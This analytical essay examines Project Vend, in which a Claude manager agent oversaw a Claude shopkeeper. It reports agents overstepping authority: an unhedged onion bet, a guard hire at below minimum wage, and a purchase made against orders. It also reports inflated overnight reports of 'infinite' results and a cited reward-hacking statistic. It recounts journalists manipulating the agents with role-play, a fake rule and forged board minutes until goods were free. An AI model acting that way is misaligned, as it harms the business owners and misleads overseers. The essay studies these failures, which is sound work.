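The totals in Anthropic's report don't show whether Seymour Cash noticed mistakes that Claudius had missed. Individual incidents are better evidence, at least when we know what each agent had been told and who spotted the problem. Anthropic describes three useful ones from its own shop, and a fourth comes from the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

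These four incidents can't show how often the manager caught the shopkeeper's mistakes. Anthropic chose its three as examples of what went wrong, and it had less reason to report a bad deal that the manager quietly stopped. Some of the manager's hundred or more refusals may have corrected real mistakes. But the incidents do help show where the supervision failed.

### The onion contract

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. According to Anthropic, neither Claudius nor Seymour Cash saw any problem with this. Seymour Cash wrote to the engineer, called the idea brilliant and drafted the terms.

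The contract covered 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions from another supplier in January. If the January price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

In effect, the shop was betting that onions would get cheaper. If they cost $1.00 a pound in January, it would owe the engineer $140. If they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe it $60. The shop could win at most $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no limit. Seymour Cash asked for no fee for taking this risk. It took the $0.65 price from the middle of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80, and its message included no forecast for January. It also suggested using the same arrangement for other bulk purchases.

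Another staff member then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans contracts fixing a price today for onions to be delivered later. Seymour Cash apologised for its "initial overreach" and cancelled the plan.

The act may not have applied to this deal, although Anthropic says it bans contracts of exactly this kind. The ban, now *7 U.S.C. § 13-1* (2024), covers only contracts made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", meaning an organised exchange, and this was a private deal over Slack between an office shop and one engineer. Other rules on private bets about commodity prices might have applied. Neither agent raised the legal question before a person did.

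The financial terms are a clearer failure, because spotting the problem took no legal knowledge. The manager's own message contained all the necessary figures. Seymour Cash had told Claudius in its third-quarter message not to price anything below a 50% margin, and this contract had no margin. A manager who put profit first should have asked how much the shop would earn.

This is the best evidence in Project Vend that the two agents shared a blind spot. Seymour Cash was writing to the customer directly, so a misleading report from Claudius is unlikely to explain its mistake. It was also more active in the mistake than Claudius, since it turned a vague request into a specific bet. A human manager might well have missed the 1958 law too, but would probably have hesitated to insure a colleague against changes in the price of onions without charging for it.

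Seymour Cash dropped the plan as soon as someone objected. Anthropic does not mention either agent checking whether the objection was correct. That did no harm, since the contract was a bad idea anyway, but the manager had accepted the engineer's proposal and then a colleague's legal claim, apparently on trust both times.

### The shoplifting report

A member of Anthropic's education team told Claudius they had seen several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of finding out who they were. It then asked the staff member to become the shop's security officer and started negotiating an hourly wage.

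Another colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down, adding that the plan "would need CEO approval anyway".

Seymour Cash, the manager, does not appear in Anthropic's account of this exchange, so we can't tell whether it would have refused the wage. Its rule was that all financial decisions, which plainly include wages, needed its approval. Claudius evidently knew that it needed approval but mentioned this only after a person had objected, so having a manager did little to restrain it in this incident.

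Claudius might still have asked Seymour Cash before paying anyone, but by then the staff member could have accepted the offer and started work. Blocking the payment would have come too late to prevent the promise, which Claudius had made in an ordinary Slack message. In this case, a passing colleague stopped Claudius. For the manager to catch this kind of mistake, it would have to read Claudius's conversations with customers, or Claudius would have to recognise that it was about to make a commitment.

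### The vote on the manager's name

Customers had confused Claudius about who was in charge even before Seymour Cash started work. The founders had not named the new agent, so they asked Claudius to hold a vote on its name. Petersson told Latent Space that one person proposed "Jimmy Apples". That person convinced Claudius that he was in touch with Apple's Tim Cook and that every Apple employee supported the name, which brought it to 164,000 votes.

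Anthropic describes another dubious bloc of votes. A staff member named Mihir suggested the name "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, which Claudius believed without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive of the business.

The two accounts differ on how this happened. Anthropic says Claudius appeared to confuse naming the new agent with choosing a chief executive. Petersson says the man persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who should have the job, and then got his friends to vote for him.

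They also differ on how it ended. According to Anthropic, the project's overseers had to take control back and give the role to their existing choice, Seymour Cash. Petersson says the man resigned the next day. Both could be true, for instance if the overseers asked him to step down. Petersson was speaking from memory months later and could not recall where the name Seymour Cash came from, so Anthropic's written account is probably more reliable where the two conflict.

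The vote took place before Seymour Cash became manager, so it tests only Claudius. But it showed that customers could change who Claudius believed its chief executive was by talking to it, and Seymour Cash could supervise Claudius only if Claudius got this right. Anyone who wanted to get around the manager could try to persuade Claudius that the manager had lost its authority, as a reporter later did.

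### The newsroom's first week

After its own staff tired of red teaming the shop (trying to make it fail to find its weaknesses), Anthropic gave the job to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the trial in the Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (2025).

The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached, and it had no sensors or door locks. Stern stocked it and logged what was inside. In the first version, which had no manager, Claudius started with $1,000, and Stern had to approve its purchases.

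At first Claudius said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Katherine Long, a reporter, spent hours trying to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and eventually talked it into making everything free for what was meant to be two hours. Then Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero when he demanded that it stop charging for goods.

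Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and the newsroom gave them all away. By this point the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

A person was supposed to approve each purchase, so the loss does not cleanly measure what an unsupervised shopkeeper does. Stern was testing the machine for an article and may have had little reason to block its strangest orders.

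In both the onion contract and Barry's trick, a member of staff cited a rule, and an agent changed course without any reported attempt to check it. This saved the shop at Anthropic from a bad deal, but in the newsroom it made everything free. An agent that accepts any claim about the rules will make the right decision only when the claim is correct.

### The second version

After about a week, the newsroom switched to the newer setup, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius went back to refusing the journalists' requests. This is the clearest published example of the manager correcting something Claudius had done. The Journal does not say how long the correction lasted.

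We can't credit the manager alone for this, because several other things changed at the same time.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| **Manager** | None | Seymour Cash |
| **Purchases** | A person approved them | Claudius could place individual orders of up to $80 by itself |
| **Length** | About a week | About two weeks |
| **Customers** | A handful, then nearly 70 | The same newsroom, with a week's practice |
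| **What made everything free** | An invented company rule | Forged board documents |

Some of these changes should have made the shop safer. A newer model might have ended the free promotion without being told to, and a restart may have helped by removing the conversations that had worn Claudius down, although the Journal does not say whether the second version started with an empty history. Other changes should have made the shop easier to exploit, because Claudius now had more freedom to spend and the journalists had learned which approaches worked.

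A fair comparison would require two shops running on Sonnet 4.5, one with Seymour Cash and one without, under the same spending limits and the same attacks.

### The forged board documents

Long returned with a PDF meant to prove that the shop was a public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. The shop's mission supposedly included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's employees. She also made up notes from a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all for-profit vending, and named people in the Slack channel as board members.

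The Wall Street Journal published the start of the agents' private conversation about this, in which both responded well at first. Claudius told Seymour Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and listed their claims. It called the notes an apparent attempt at fraud, meant to take over the chief executive's authority, and asked for immediate attention.

Seymour Cash told Claudius to make Long get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on the record. If she could not, Claudius should publicly call the notes fabricated. Until then, Seymour Cash's authority stood, and Claudius was to accept no orders based on the notes. Claudius had already recognised the problem, and Seymour Cash did a manager's job by adding a way to settle it and a rule to follow until then.

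The Journal says that the manager then "went into a tailspin" and talked things through with Claudius before accepting the board's decision.

The Journal's article does not settle what happened in the missing part of the conversation. Long may have produced more false evidence, or someone in the channel may have confirmed the meeting as a joke. Claudius may have changed its mind first and then persuaded Seymour Cash. The two may also have talked each other out of a correct conclusion without any new evidence, much as Backlund described them doing when they discussed discounts.

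Neither agent noticed anything wrong with the onion contract, but in the newsroom both recognised the documents as a probable fraud and acted on them anyway. Better detection of forgeries would not have been enough, since Claudius had already detected this one, and the shop needed a manager that would stick to its own condition until someone met it.

The condition was also weak. The four people Seymour Cash named included a Rob and a Joanna, who were presumably Barry and Stern. If so, Seymour Cash was relying for confirmation on a man who had already tricked Claudius and on the reporter writing about the experiment. Any of the four could have backed up the forgery for fun. The obvious place to ask was Andon Labs, which had set up the machine and knew that there was no such board, but the published messages do not mention contacting it.

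### Whether a full context window explains the failure

Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window had filled up. As instructions, conversations and history accumulated, the model had more to process and could more easily stray from its goals and limits. This is plausible, since Claudius became more lenient in the first version as the number of messages grew. But the number of people trying to trick it also grew, so the newsroom trial can't separate the effect of a full window from that of constant persuasion.

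The earlier Vending-Bench simulation gives some evidence on this, though it tested older models. For each of nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day it stopped selling with the average day its context window filled up. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before.

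The low correlation depends heavily on a single model, however. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, although its window did not fill until day 111. The published averages for the other eight models give a correlation of about 0.81. Even this would not show that full windows caused the failures. A model that produced a lot of text each simulated day would fill its window sooner and get through fewer days before the run ended at 2,000 messages, which would lower both averages.

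Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse, which supports the idea that more text can distract a model. But performance also declined over time with the smallest window, so a crowded context may make failures more likely but may not be necessary for them.

Neither company has published how full the context windows were in the newsroom. Their explanation is also about Claudius, but Seymour Cash was a separate instance with its own context. The explanation would cover Seymour Cash only if its window had also filled up or it had picked up the false belief from Claudius's messages. A simple test would be to show the forged documents to a new copy of Seymour Cash with the same prompt and almost no history. If the new copy also accepted them, a full window could not be the main cause.

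If the companies are right, their explanation suggests a way to improve a manager without changing the model. Seymour Cash's best response to the forgery was its first one, before the long discussion with Claudius. Andon Labs could have sent the same question to a fresh instance of the same model, with only the evidence and the shop's rules in its context, and required its agreement before any change to who was in charge. The fresh instance would not have spent hours talking to Claudius.

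Graham told the Journal that the model also had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude, so the result may not apply to other Claude products. This difference is less useful for explaining why the manager failed, because guardrails against dangerous requests would not necessarily stop an agent from believing false board minutes. Neither phase had special defences against manipulation, so the trial does not show how the two agents would have performed with them.

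### What the manager could see

Seymour Cash learned about much of the business from Claudius, which would have made it a weak check even if it had been a different model or an experienced human manager. Even a perfect manager relying on Claudius's reports could catch only the mistakes that Claudius recognised and reported, or happened to mention, and Claudius most needed a manager for the ones it did not recognise. For example, Claudius offered to hire a guard, apparently without telling Seymour Cash.

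Relying on Claudius's reports is also a problem when they are honest but wrong. If Seymour Cash had already been the manager during the vote on its name, Claudius might have reported in good faith that an entire department had voted for "Big Dawg". A manager that saw only this report would have had no reason to doubt the result, and would have had to check the votes to discover the problem.

Seymour Cash would have been better placed to catch mistakes if it could have seen prices, purchase costs and promises to customers directly, and reached Andon Labs through a channel that customers could not imitate. Its Slack link to staff was no substitute, because people who wanted something from the shop could use it too. In the newsroom, asking Andon Labs a single question could have exposed the forgery.

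The manager would also need a way to stop an action in time. Backlund told Latent Space about a later incident, when the agents could buy things online themselves. Seymour Cash said it would order a certain item itself and told Claudius not to buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until the purchase was complete. Seymour Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders. Software that held each purchase until the manager approved it would have prevented the problem, whichever model was the manager.

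Better information would still not have prevented the onion contract, because Seymour Cash had written the terms itself. It also would not have made Seymour Cash hold out against the forged documents, because Claudius had already warned it about them.

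## The all-night conversations between manager and shopkeeper

In phase two, the organisers sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and its manager had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Claudius had already drifted by itself in phase one, when it spent about a day claiming to be a person in a blazer. A manager might have noticed such an episode and brought Claudius back to the shop's business, but in these overnight conversations the manager drifted too.

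Anthropic published one exchange from these nights, a message from Seymour Cash and Claudius's reply. Seymour Cash wrote "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and added emojis of a star and a gem. It then announced an "ultimate final achievement". In 12 hours and 47 minutes, the business had gone from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. (In business, a pipeline is the sales a company expects from deals still in progress.)

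Claudius answered "PERFECT!" and called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement. It repeated Seymour Cash's slogan, the duration and the $527, and exaggerated some of the other claims. The "ultimate final achievement" became one "beyond all existence", and the four continents became "4 continents transcendent". Claudius also listed 27 notes "chronicling ultimate journey". Anthropic may have shortened Seymour Cash's message, so some of these additions could have been in the original.

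The $527 may be real, since Seymour Cash once reported revenue of $408.75 for a single day. But the pipeline could not have been infinite, and the shop had machines on two continents at most. If Claudius really saved the 27 notes, they could have caused trouble later, because an agent checking its records would have found them, as it would have found the invented security meeting from phase one. Anthropic does not say whether the notes existed.

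A manager with distinct judgment would have steered the conversation back to the shop or ended it. Seymour Cash did neither in this exchange, although it had told Claudius to "execute with discipline" in its third-quarter message. We can't tell which agent stopped talking about business first, because the excerpt apparently comes from the end of a very long conversation. By then the manager was writing in the same style as the shopkeeper, and people, rather than the manager, noticed the problem in the morning.

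Anthropic does not say on how many nights this happened. If Seymour Cash ever cut a rambling conversation short, people would have been less likely to notice, because they would not have woken up to a long exchange.

### Andon Labs' search through the messages

Petersson told Latent Space that the longer the agents talked, the more existential and religious their messages became, and the more capital letters they used. Backlund recalled finding that the agents had been sending each other "infinite emojis" and using up tokens, which cost money.

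Andon Labs once analysed the agents' messages by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can find clusters of related messages without anyone choosing the topics in advance. A language model then labelled the clusters, and one cluster's labels included "religious", "existential" and "transcendence".

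The cluster suggests that the published exchange was not a one-off, because Petersson said the analysis covered all the agents' records, whereas Anthropic chose its excerpt. But Andon Labs has not published how many messages were in the cluster, what share of the total they made up, or how many nights they came from. Two agents that reply to each other all night can produce many similar messages, so a few such nights might be enough to form a cluster.

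### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

In a footnote to its report on the shop, Anthropic points to a similar finding in the system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), which describes Anthropic's tests of its new models. Researchers connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk, with minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90–100% of the conversations, the two instances soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely before turning to spiritual or poetic language. By the 30th turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and the messages often contained emojis or just empty space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points.

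Anthropic also counted words and emojis in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. "Perfect" appeared in all of them and "eternal" in 99.5%, and both words occur in the exchange from the shop. The star emoji that Seymour Cash used appeared in 57%.

A single conversation can distort an average, as one did with the emoji counts. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total. One night of runaway conversation could have similarly skewed Andon Labs' cluster.

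Unlike in this test, the shop's agents ran on Sonnet models and had a business to run. Their published exchange also sounds more like a victory speech than a meditation, and it does not mention consciousness.

Later tests provide a closer match. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reported 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several Claude models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of those between instances of Sonnet 4, the model that first ran the phase two shop. The system card describes the bliss state as long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis, which fits the shop's exchange well. Conversations between instances of Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emojis, and 32% of them reached this state.

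### What newer models do

In the same tests, this pattern disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onwards, but many conversations between newer models still broke down. About 66% of those between instances of Sonnet 4.6 and 57% of those between instances of Opus 4.6 ended with the two exchanging single emojis. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. A newer manager and shopkeeper might therefore sound less mystical but still spend the night in unproductive conversation.

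In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found that the bliss state still sometimes occurs. They had six models from six companies each talk to a copy of itself for 60 messages, and several ended up in it. Only one, Sonnet 4.5, was a Claude model, so the state can't be peculiar to Claude. Using another company's model for the manager would not necessarily have prevented the problem, especially if the shopkeeper ran on the same model.

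The bliss state may also be less dangerous than it looks. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested the models on risky requests and found that they responded safely more often after talking to a copy of themselves. Conversations that reached the bliss state led to the best results overall. This would not have helped the shop much, because Claudius was already good at refusing harmful requests and its weakness was giving discounts.

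### Petersson's hypothesis and some simpler causes

Petersson suspects that the agents turned back into helpful assistants overnight because their context windows held little except their own messages, but he said he did not know whether this was right.

The part about the context is plausible, because after hundreds of celebratory messages, another one is a likely continuation. A second agent may not be necessary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that a single instance can reach a comparable state when a prompt keeps directing it to attend to its own processing, and that models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families then produced claims of having experiences. These claims differ from the shop's boasts about revenue, but the result suggests that a model can drift just by responding to its own output for long enough.

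A simpler cause of the all-night conversations is that the agents had no good way to stop. Seymour Cash called its message "final" and "complete", and Claudius promised an "ultimate final response and conclusion". Two people would probably have stopped there. But if the software passed every message to the other agent and asked for a reply, even a farewell would have kept the conversation going. The first shop's automatic reminders to continue the mission would have made this worse, but Andon Labs has not said whether it kept them in phase two.

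Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 support this explanation. When the two instances could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language and emojis appeared. The tendency may still have been there, since the same conversations might have reached the bliss state if they had continued. But a way to stop would probably have prevented the worst of the all-night conversations between the shop's agents.

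Two agents can agree to end a conversation and still be unable to stop. In one conversation between instances of Mythos Preview, each promised to let the other have the last word, but the next message was a turtle emoji.

The agents may also have drifted because they had little to do at night. In later tests, Anthropic observed that models without an outside goal lacked direction. Some pairs invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns. Claudius and Seymour Cash did have a goal, but they would have had less to discuss when few customers were writing and no deliveries were arriving.

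But having a task does not fully prevent the problem. Anthropic also ran automated safety tests in which Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and it still reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. In one case, it began by planning a hidden criminal network and ended with lines about a "gateless gate". A conversation of nearly 13 hours could easily run to more than 50 turns, which would have given the shop's agents more time to drift than the models in these tests.

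Mutual praise could explain why the messages became so extreme. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the bliss state to a game of Chinese whispers played with AI art, where the pictures become caricatures. On this account, each reply slightly exaggerates a tendency in the message before it, and the exaggerations add up.

As an invented example, suppose each reply is 5% more enthusiastic than the last. Enthusiasm doubles after about 15 replies and reaches roughly 130 times its starting level after 100. But if Claudius's replies were 5% more enthusiastic and the manager's were 5% less, the two effects would almost cancel out. The manager could have prevented the escalation by being a little less enthusiastic than Claudius each time, even without any special insight into what was going wrong.

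Seymour Cash's instructions may have made this harder. The founders had prompted it to be "super capitalistic", and even its third-quarter message praised Claudius's "excellent execution" and ended with a call to "build the empire". The four continents and the infinite pipeline sound like an exaggerated version of this role. The agents also kept the format of a business report, with revenue, duration and a list of results. The exchange therefore gives little sign that the manager had dropped its role and gone back to being an ordinary assistant, as it would have under Petersson's hypothesis.

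### Where the conversations end up

The simpler causes explain why a conversation might run on and become more extreme, but not why it ended in transcendence. Two agents told to maximise profit might instead have spent the night demanding ever higher margins. The turn towards transcendence may depend on the model's training, which would support at least part of what Petersson says.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Ko and Geiping had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. In some pairs, both agents ran on the same model, but one had to support a position and the other had to oppose it. Like Andon Labs, Ko and Geiping turned the messages into embeddings to compare them.

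The debates started out similar, but when both agents were copies of the same model, they ended in a region characteristic of that model. Each model's endings were closer to one another than to those of any other model. The pattern also appeared when both agents had a neutral role, so it did not depend on giving them opposite sides.

This suggests that different roles may not stop two copies of a model from ending up with a similar style. But a manager could come to sound like the shopkeeper and still refuse a discount. Ko and Geiping also measured the agents' opinions and found that debates between copies did not consistently make those opinions more extreme. The debates were also much shorter than the all-night conversations in the shop, and they were about public policy rather than running a business.

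It's also unclear whether a model in this state has returned to being an assistant. Ko and Geiping cite work by Lu and colleagues on models that drift away from their usual assistant character in long conversations, especially when they start reflecting on themselves. This is nearly the opposite of Petersson's hypothesis. Ko and Geiping also describe the view that, without a human partner, a model settles into whatever behaviour its training reinforced most. This is closer to his hypothesis, but users might not recognise that behaviour as a helpful assistant's. Anthropic says the bliss state emerged without intentional training for it.

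Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested how much a role changes a model's answers about the world. Telling a model "You are a tax accountant" had only a small effect on how good or safe it rated the world, which fits the idea that much of the model stays the same beneath a role. It had a larger effect on more specific views, and made models more favourable towards hierarchical authority, for example. The role prompts were also single sentences, so the results don't show what a much more forceful prompt like the manager's can do.

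### One explanation for two failures

Petersson hypothesises that a habit of agreeing could explain both why Seymour Cash gave in over discounts and why the two agents talked about transcendence all night. An agreeable manager would grant the favours Claudius asks for and boast back when Claudius boasts. But this is a guess, and Petersson gives no evidence that the two behaviours share a cause.

Andon Labs could look for such evidence in its records. If the hypothesis is right, Seymour Cash should have approved more requests after a long conversation with Claudius than at the start, and its messages should have become more like those of the same model without a role. The embeddings that revealed the religious cluster could help test this, but Andon Labs has published neither comparison.

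The available evidence suggests that the two problems can occur separately, so a model that no longer rambles about eternity may be just as easy to persuade. In Anthropic's tests, the celebratory messages in capitals disappeared with the 4.5 generation. But the manager in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom ran on Sonnet 4.5, and it still let a reporter with forged documents make everything free. However, accepting a forgery is not quite the same as granting a discount, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues did find the bliss state in some recent models.

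### How better prompts helped

Anthropic says "more aggressive prompting" eventually solved some of the manager's problems, including its habit of rambling about spiritual matters all night. Anthropic has not published the new prompt or said how often the conversations happened before and after the change.

The new prompt may not be the only reason the celebratory messages stopped, because the shop also moved from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5 during phase two. If Anthropic made both changes around the same time, the new model might have stopped the messages without the new prompt. Running Sonnet 4.0 overnight with each prompt would have separated the two effects.

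If the prompt did work while the model stayed the same, then sharing weights did not make the all-night conversations inevitable, since different instructions could keep two instances of the same model on topic. The weights could still have contributed, because the agents needed a firm instruction to stop them doing something nobody had asked for.

The weights also affect how well a prompt works. The Claude 4 system card gives an example from programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. An instruction not to cheat reduced Sonnet 4's cheating rate from 51% to 7%. The same instruction didn't help Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first shop, whose rate was 78% without it and 80% with it. Similarly, a better prompt might have fixed the manager's behavior if it ran on Sonnet 4.0 but failed with an older model.

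The manager's original prompt was already forceful, but we don't know whether it included any instruction about when to stop talking. The new prompt may have worked because it addressed the actual problem, just as Claudius's prices improved once it had to look up costs before quoting. In both cases, though, people had to notice the problem and write the instruction. Seymour Cash's all-night conversations ended because its supervisors intervened, and a manager with distinct judgment would not have needed them to.

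## Dividing the work: the merchandise agent and the later split of duties

Anthropic considered Clothius, the merchandise maker, a more successful addition to the shop than Seymour Cash, the manager, although Clothius had the advantage of taking over goods that customers already wanted. Clothius also supervised nobody, so comparing the two helps separate the benefit of an extra worker from the benefit of a second opinion, either of which a second copy of a model might offer.

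### From a request to a T-shirt

Anthropic has not published a record of a complete merchandise order, but its description of the tools shows roughly how one would work. If an employee asked for a hat with a particular picture on it, Clothius would make the design to their specifications and order the hat, and people would handle the delivery.

At some point Clothius had to price the hat, which meant finding out what it would cost to make and adding a margin. Anthropic does not say how Clothius did this, whether it needed Seymour Cash's approval, or whether customers paid in advance.

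Customers are likely to catch a design mistake, because they don't want a hat with the wrong picture on it, but they have no reason to report a price that is too low. Anthropic blames many of the agents' problems on their helpfulness. That helpfulness suits a designer, whose job is to give customers what they ask for, and becomes a problem only when the designer also sets prices.

### What sold and what it earned

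Clothius mostly made clothing, but its most popular custom product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Anthropic says many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. According to The Decoder, the stress ball came first in Anthropic's chart of the 15 best-selling products across all the machines, with a profit margin of over 40%.

A figure described as "over 40 percent" was probably less than 50%, so it may have broken the manager's 50% minimum. That rule may never have applied to Clothius, or may have lapsed by then. If Clothius had followed it, the best-selling product would have cost more and might have sold less well.

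The shop's own "Vendings and Stuff" hats did much worse. Anthropic says they sold very cheaply and that it is not entirely sure why. The Decoder reports a 50% loss per hat, despite moderate demand. If this is a share of the selling price, as profit margins usually are, a hat that cost $15 to make would have sold for $10. A $10 stress ball with a 40% margin would earn $4, so the shop would have to sell five stress balls to cover the loss on four hats.

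Clothius sold the hats, a popular product, for less than the shop had paid, just as Claudius had done with the tungsten cubes in phase one. Giving the model a narrower job did not rule out this mistake. Clothius may have treated the hats as advertising, misjudged their cost, or given in to customers who wanted them cheaper.

The manager, Seymour Cash, did not prevent the losses on the hats, although it stood above Clothius in Anthropic's diagram and could set targets such as making no sales at a loss. Either it had no real control over merchandise prices, or it did not use that control. Anthropic does not mention Seymour Cash stepping in.

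Clothius did better with tungsten cubes. Anthropic reports that the agent found a way to profit from some types, though not all. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. Anthropic's wording suggests that Clothius had already made some money on the cubes before this purchase, although The Decoder writes that they became profitable after it.

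The machine probably made each engraved cube cheaper to produce, so part of the improvement came from people buying equipment rather than from an agent setting better prices. Anthropic does not say whether its profit figures include the cost of the machine or the labour to run it.

### Why merchandise did better

Anthropic credits part of Clothius's success to the clear separation of roles, which also let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. This separation might help because an agent that only makes merchandise can have shorter instructions and fewer tools to choose from, and its context window does not fill up with messages about snacks.

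The Fortune journalists' test of another Andon agent, Vendo, gives some support to this. According to Lichtenberg, Vendo lost track of several of their simultaneous orders and then "panic-ordered everything the night before the conference", with the goods only just arriving in time. Petersson said the agent was really good at a single task but got overwhelmed when people asked for a hundred things at once.

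However, Vendo's trouble may have come from the number of requests rather than their variety. A merchandise agent with a hundred hat orders would then have struggled too. Claudius's parallel branches also already kept requests separate, so one branch could have handled a T-shirt order without reading snack requests. Clothius's additions were a set of tools and presumably its own standing instructions.

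Those tools are a second possible explanation, because an agent that can produce a design and order it can sell things that an agent with only a web browser cannot easily supply. People provided the tools. In Latent Space's interview, the founders said that models were still very bad at working out which tools they needed. They said that models asked to build an inventory system, for example, tended to make it too complicated.

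Strong demand explains Clothius's high sales but not its profit, because the tungsten cubes of phase one and the branded hats both sold but lost money.

The lack of an obvious comparison price may explain more. Anyone could see that Claudius was overcharging for Coke Zero, but customers have little basis for complaining about the price of an Anthropic stress ball because nobody knows what one ought to cost. They also have less to gain by tricking the agent, since a stress ball with a company logo is harder to resell than gold, which has a known price. Anthropic mentions staff who tried to buy gold bars from the shop for less than their market value to profit from the difference.

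Engraving may have helped with tungsten for the same reason. A customer can look up the price of a plain cube, but a cube with a particular logo is harder to compare. But without a market price, the agent also has nothing to check its own price against, which may be part of what went wrong with the hats.

The separation of roles probably helped, but Anthropic's results do not show how much. One test would be to give a branch of Claudius the same design tools as Clothius and have it sell the same products for a month. If it earned similar margins, the tools and products would explain Clothius's success better than the separate role. Anthropic does not report such a test. It also does not give separate profits for the two agents, so it is unclear whether Claudius did better with food and drink after Clothius took over the merchandise.

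One of the podcast's hosts asked the founders when to create a specialised agent like Clothius instead of using another instance of an existing one. Backlund replied that they had "almost explored this too little" and that trying more arrangements was on his to-do list.

Clothius's results therefore support dividing work between copies of a model, at least when each copy has suitable tools and a product to manage. They provide little evidence about whether the copies judge independently of each other, because Anthropic describes no case in which Clothius had to assess one of Claudius's decisions or resist its arguments.

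### The manager takes on projects

The manager's job later became more like that of Clothius. By spring 2026, Seymour Cash handled new projects while Claudius dealt with daily requests. For example, Seymour Cash would handle the whole project of selling a mystery box itself. Backlund told Latent Space at the time that the agents were running on the latest Sonnet model, though he did not name the version.

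This arrangement avoids much of the trouble the two agents had with discounts in 2025, because an agent that runs a project from start to finish has less need to negotiate with its colleague. According to Backlund, Claudius's better pricing had also reduced the need for a strict manager.

But Seymour Cash may have stopped doing much supervision under the new division of work, so the change does not show that it became a better supervisor. A mystery box needs a price, just as the hats did, and Backlund did not say whether another agent or a person checked the price Seymour Cash set. If nobody did, the shop had removed a weak check and was relying on the newer model to make fewer mistakes.

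It is also unclear who decided on the new arrangement. Backlund said that the agents had "sort of" split up the work quite nicely, which could mean that they did so themselves or that the founders changed their instructions. If the agents did it themselves, that would suggest newer models are better at coordinating, but it would not show that a manager agent can recognise a colleague's bad decision.

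Backlund's account is useful as a description of how the agents worked in 2026, but it's weak evidence that the new roles made them work better. He gave no sales figures or error rates for the new arrangement, and the model had changed along with the roles. He also has an interest in the result, since his company builds these agents and most AI labs now have a vending machine that runs an instance of Claudius, according to Petersson in the same interview.

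### A purchase the manager tried to stop

The new arrangement also had problems. A couple of weeks before the interview, Backlund saw the exchange in which Claudius completed a purchase before reading the manager's order to stop. The two agents had been discussing which of them should buy the item, and Seymour Cash had claimed "full control of this situation".

Directly below this message, Claudius announced that it had just ordered the item. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. Petersson said the founders half expected Claudius to be out of work soon.

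Backlund did not say that Seymour Cash also ordered the item, so the shop may have paid only once, but the risk of duplicate orders is clear.

In the failures over discounts and the forged board documents, Claudius and Seymour Cash discussed the question and reached the wrong answer together. This time they had no chance to discuss it. Claudius could act on the manager's message only once it appeared in the text Claudius was reading, and by then Claudius had paid. Two people sharing a shopping account could have had the same problem.

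Seymour Cash disagreed with Claudius only about who should place the order. Backlund's story doesn't include either agent's view of whether the item was worth buying, so the incident is not evidence for or against the idea that copies of a model think alike.

Seymour Cash seems to have mistaken a late message for disobedience. Its claim that this was the third time is hard to assess. The earlier incidents may also have been accidents of timing, or Claudius may have deliberately ignored an order. Andon Labs had seen no such defiance in the deployment it described in August 2025, but that deployment used an older model.

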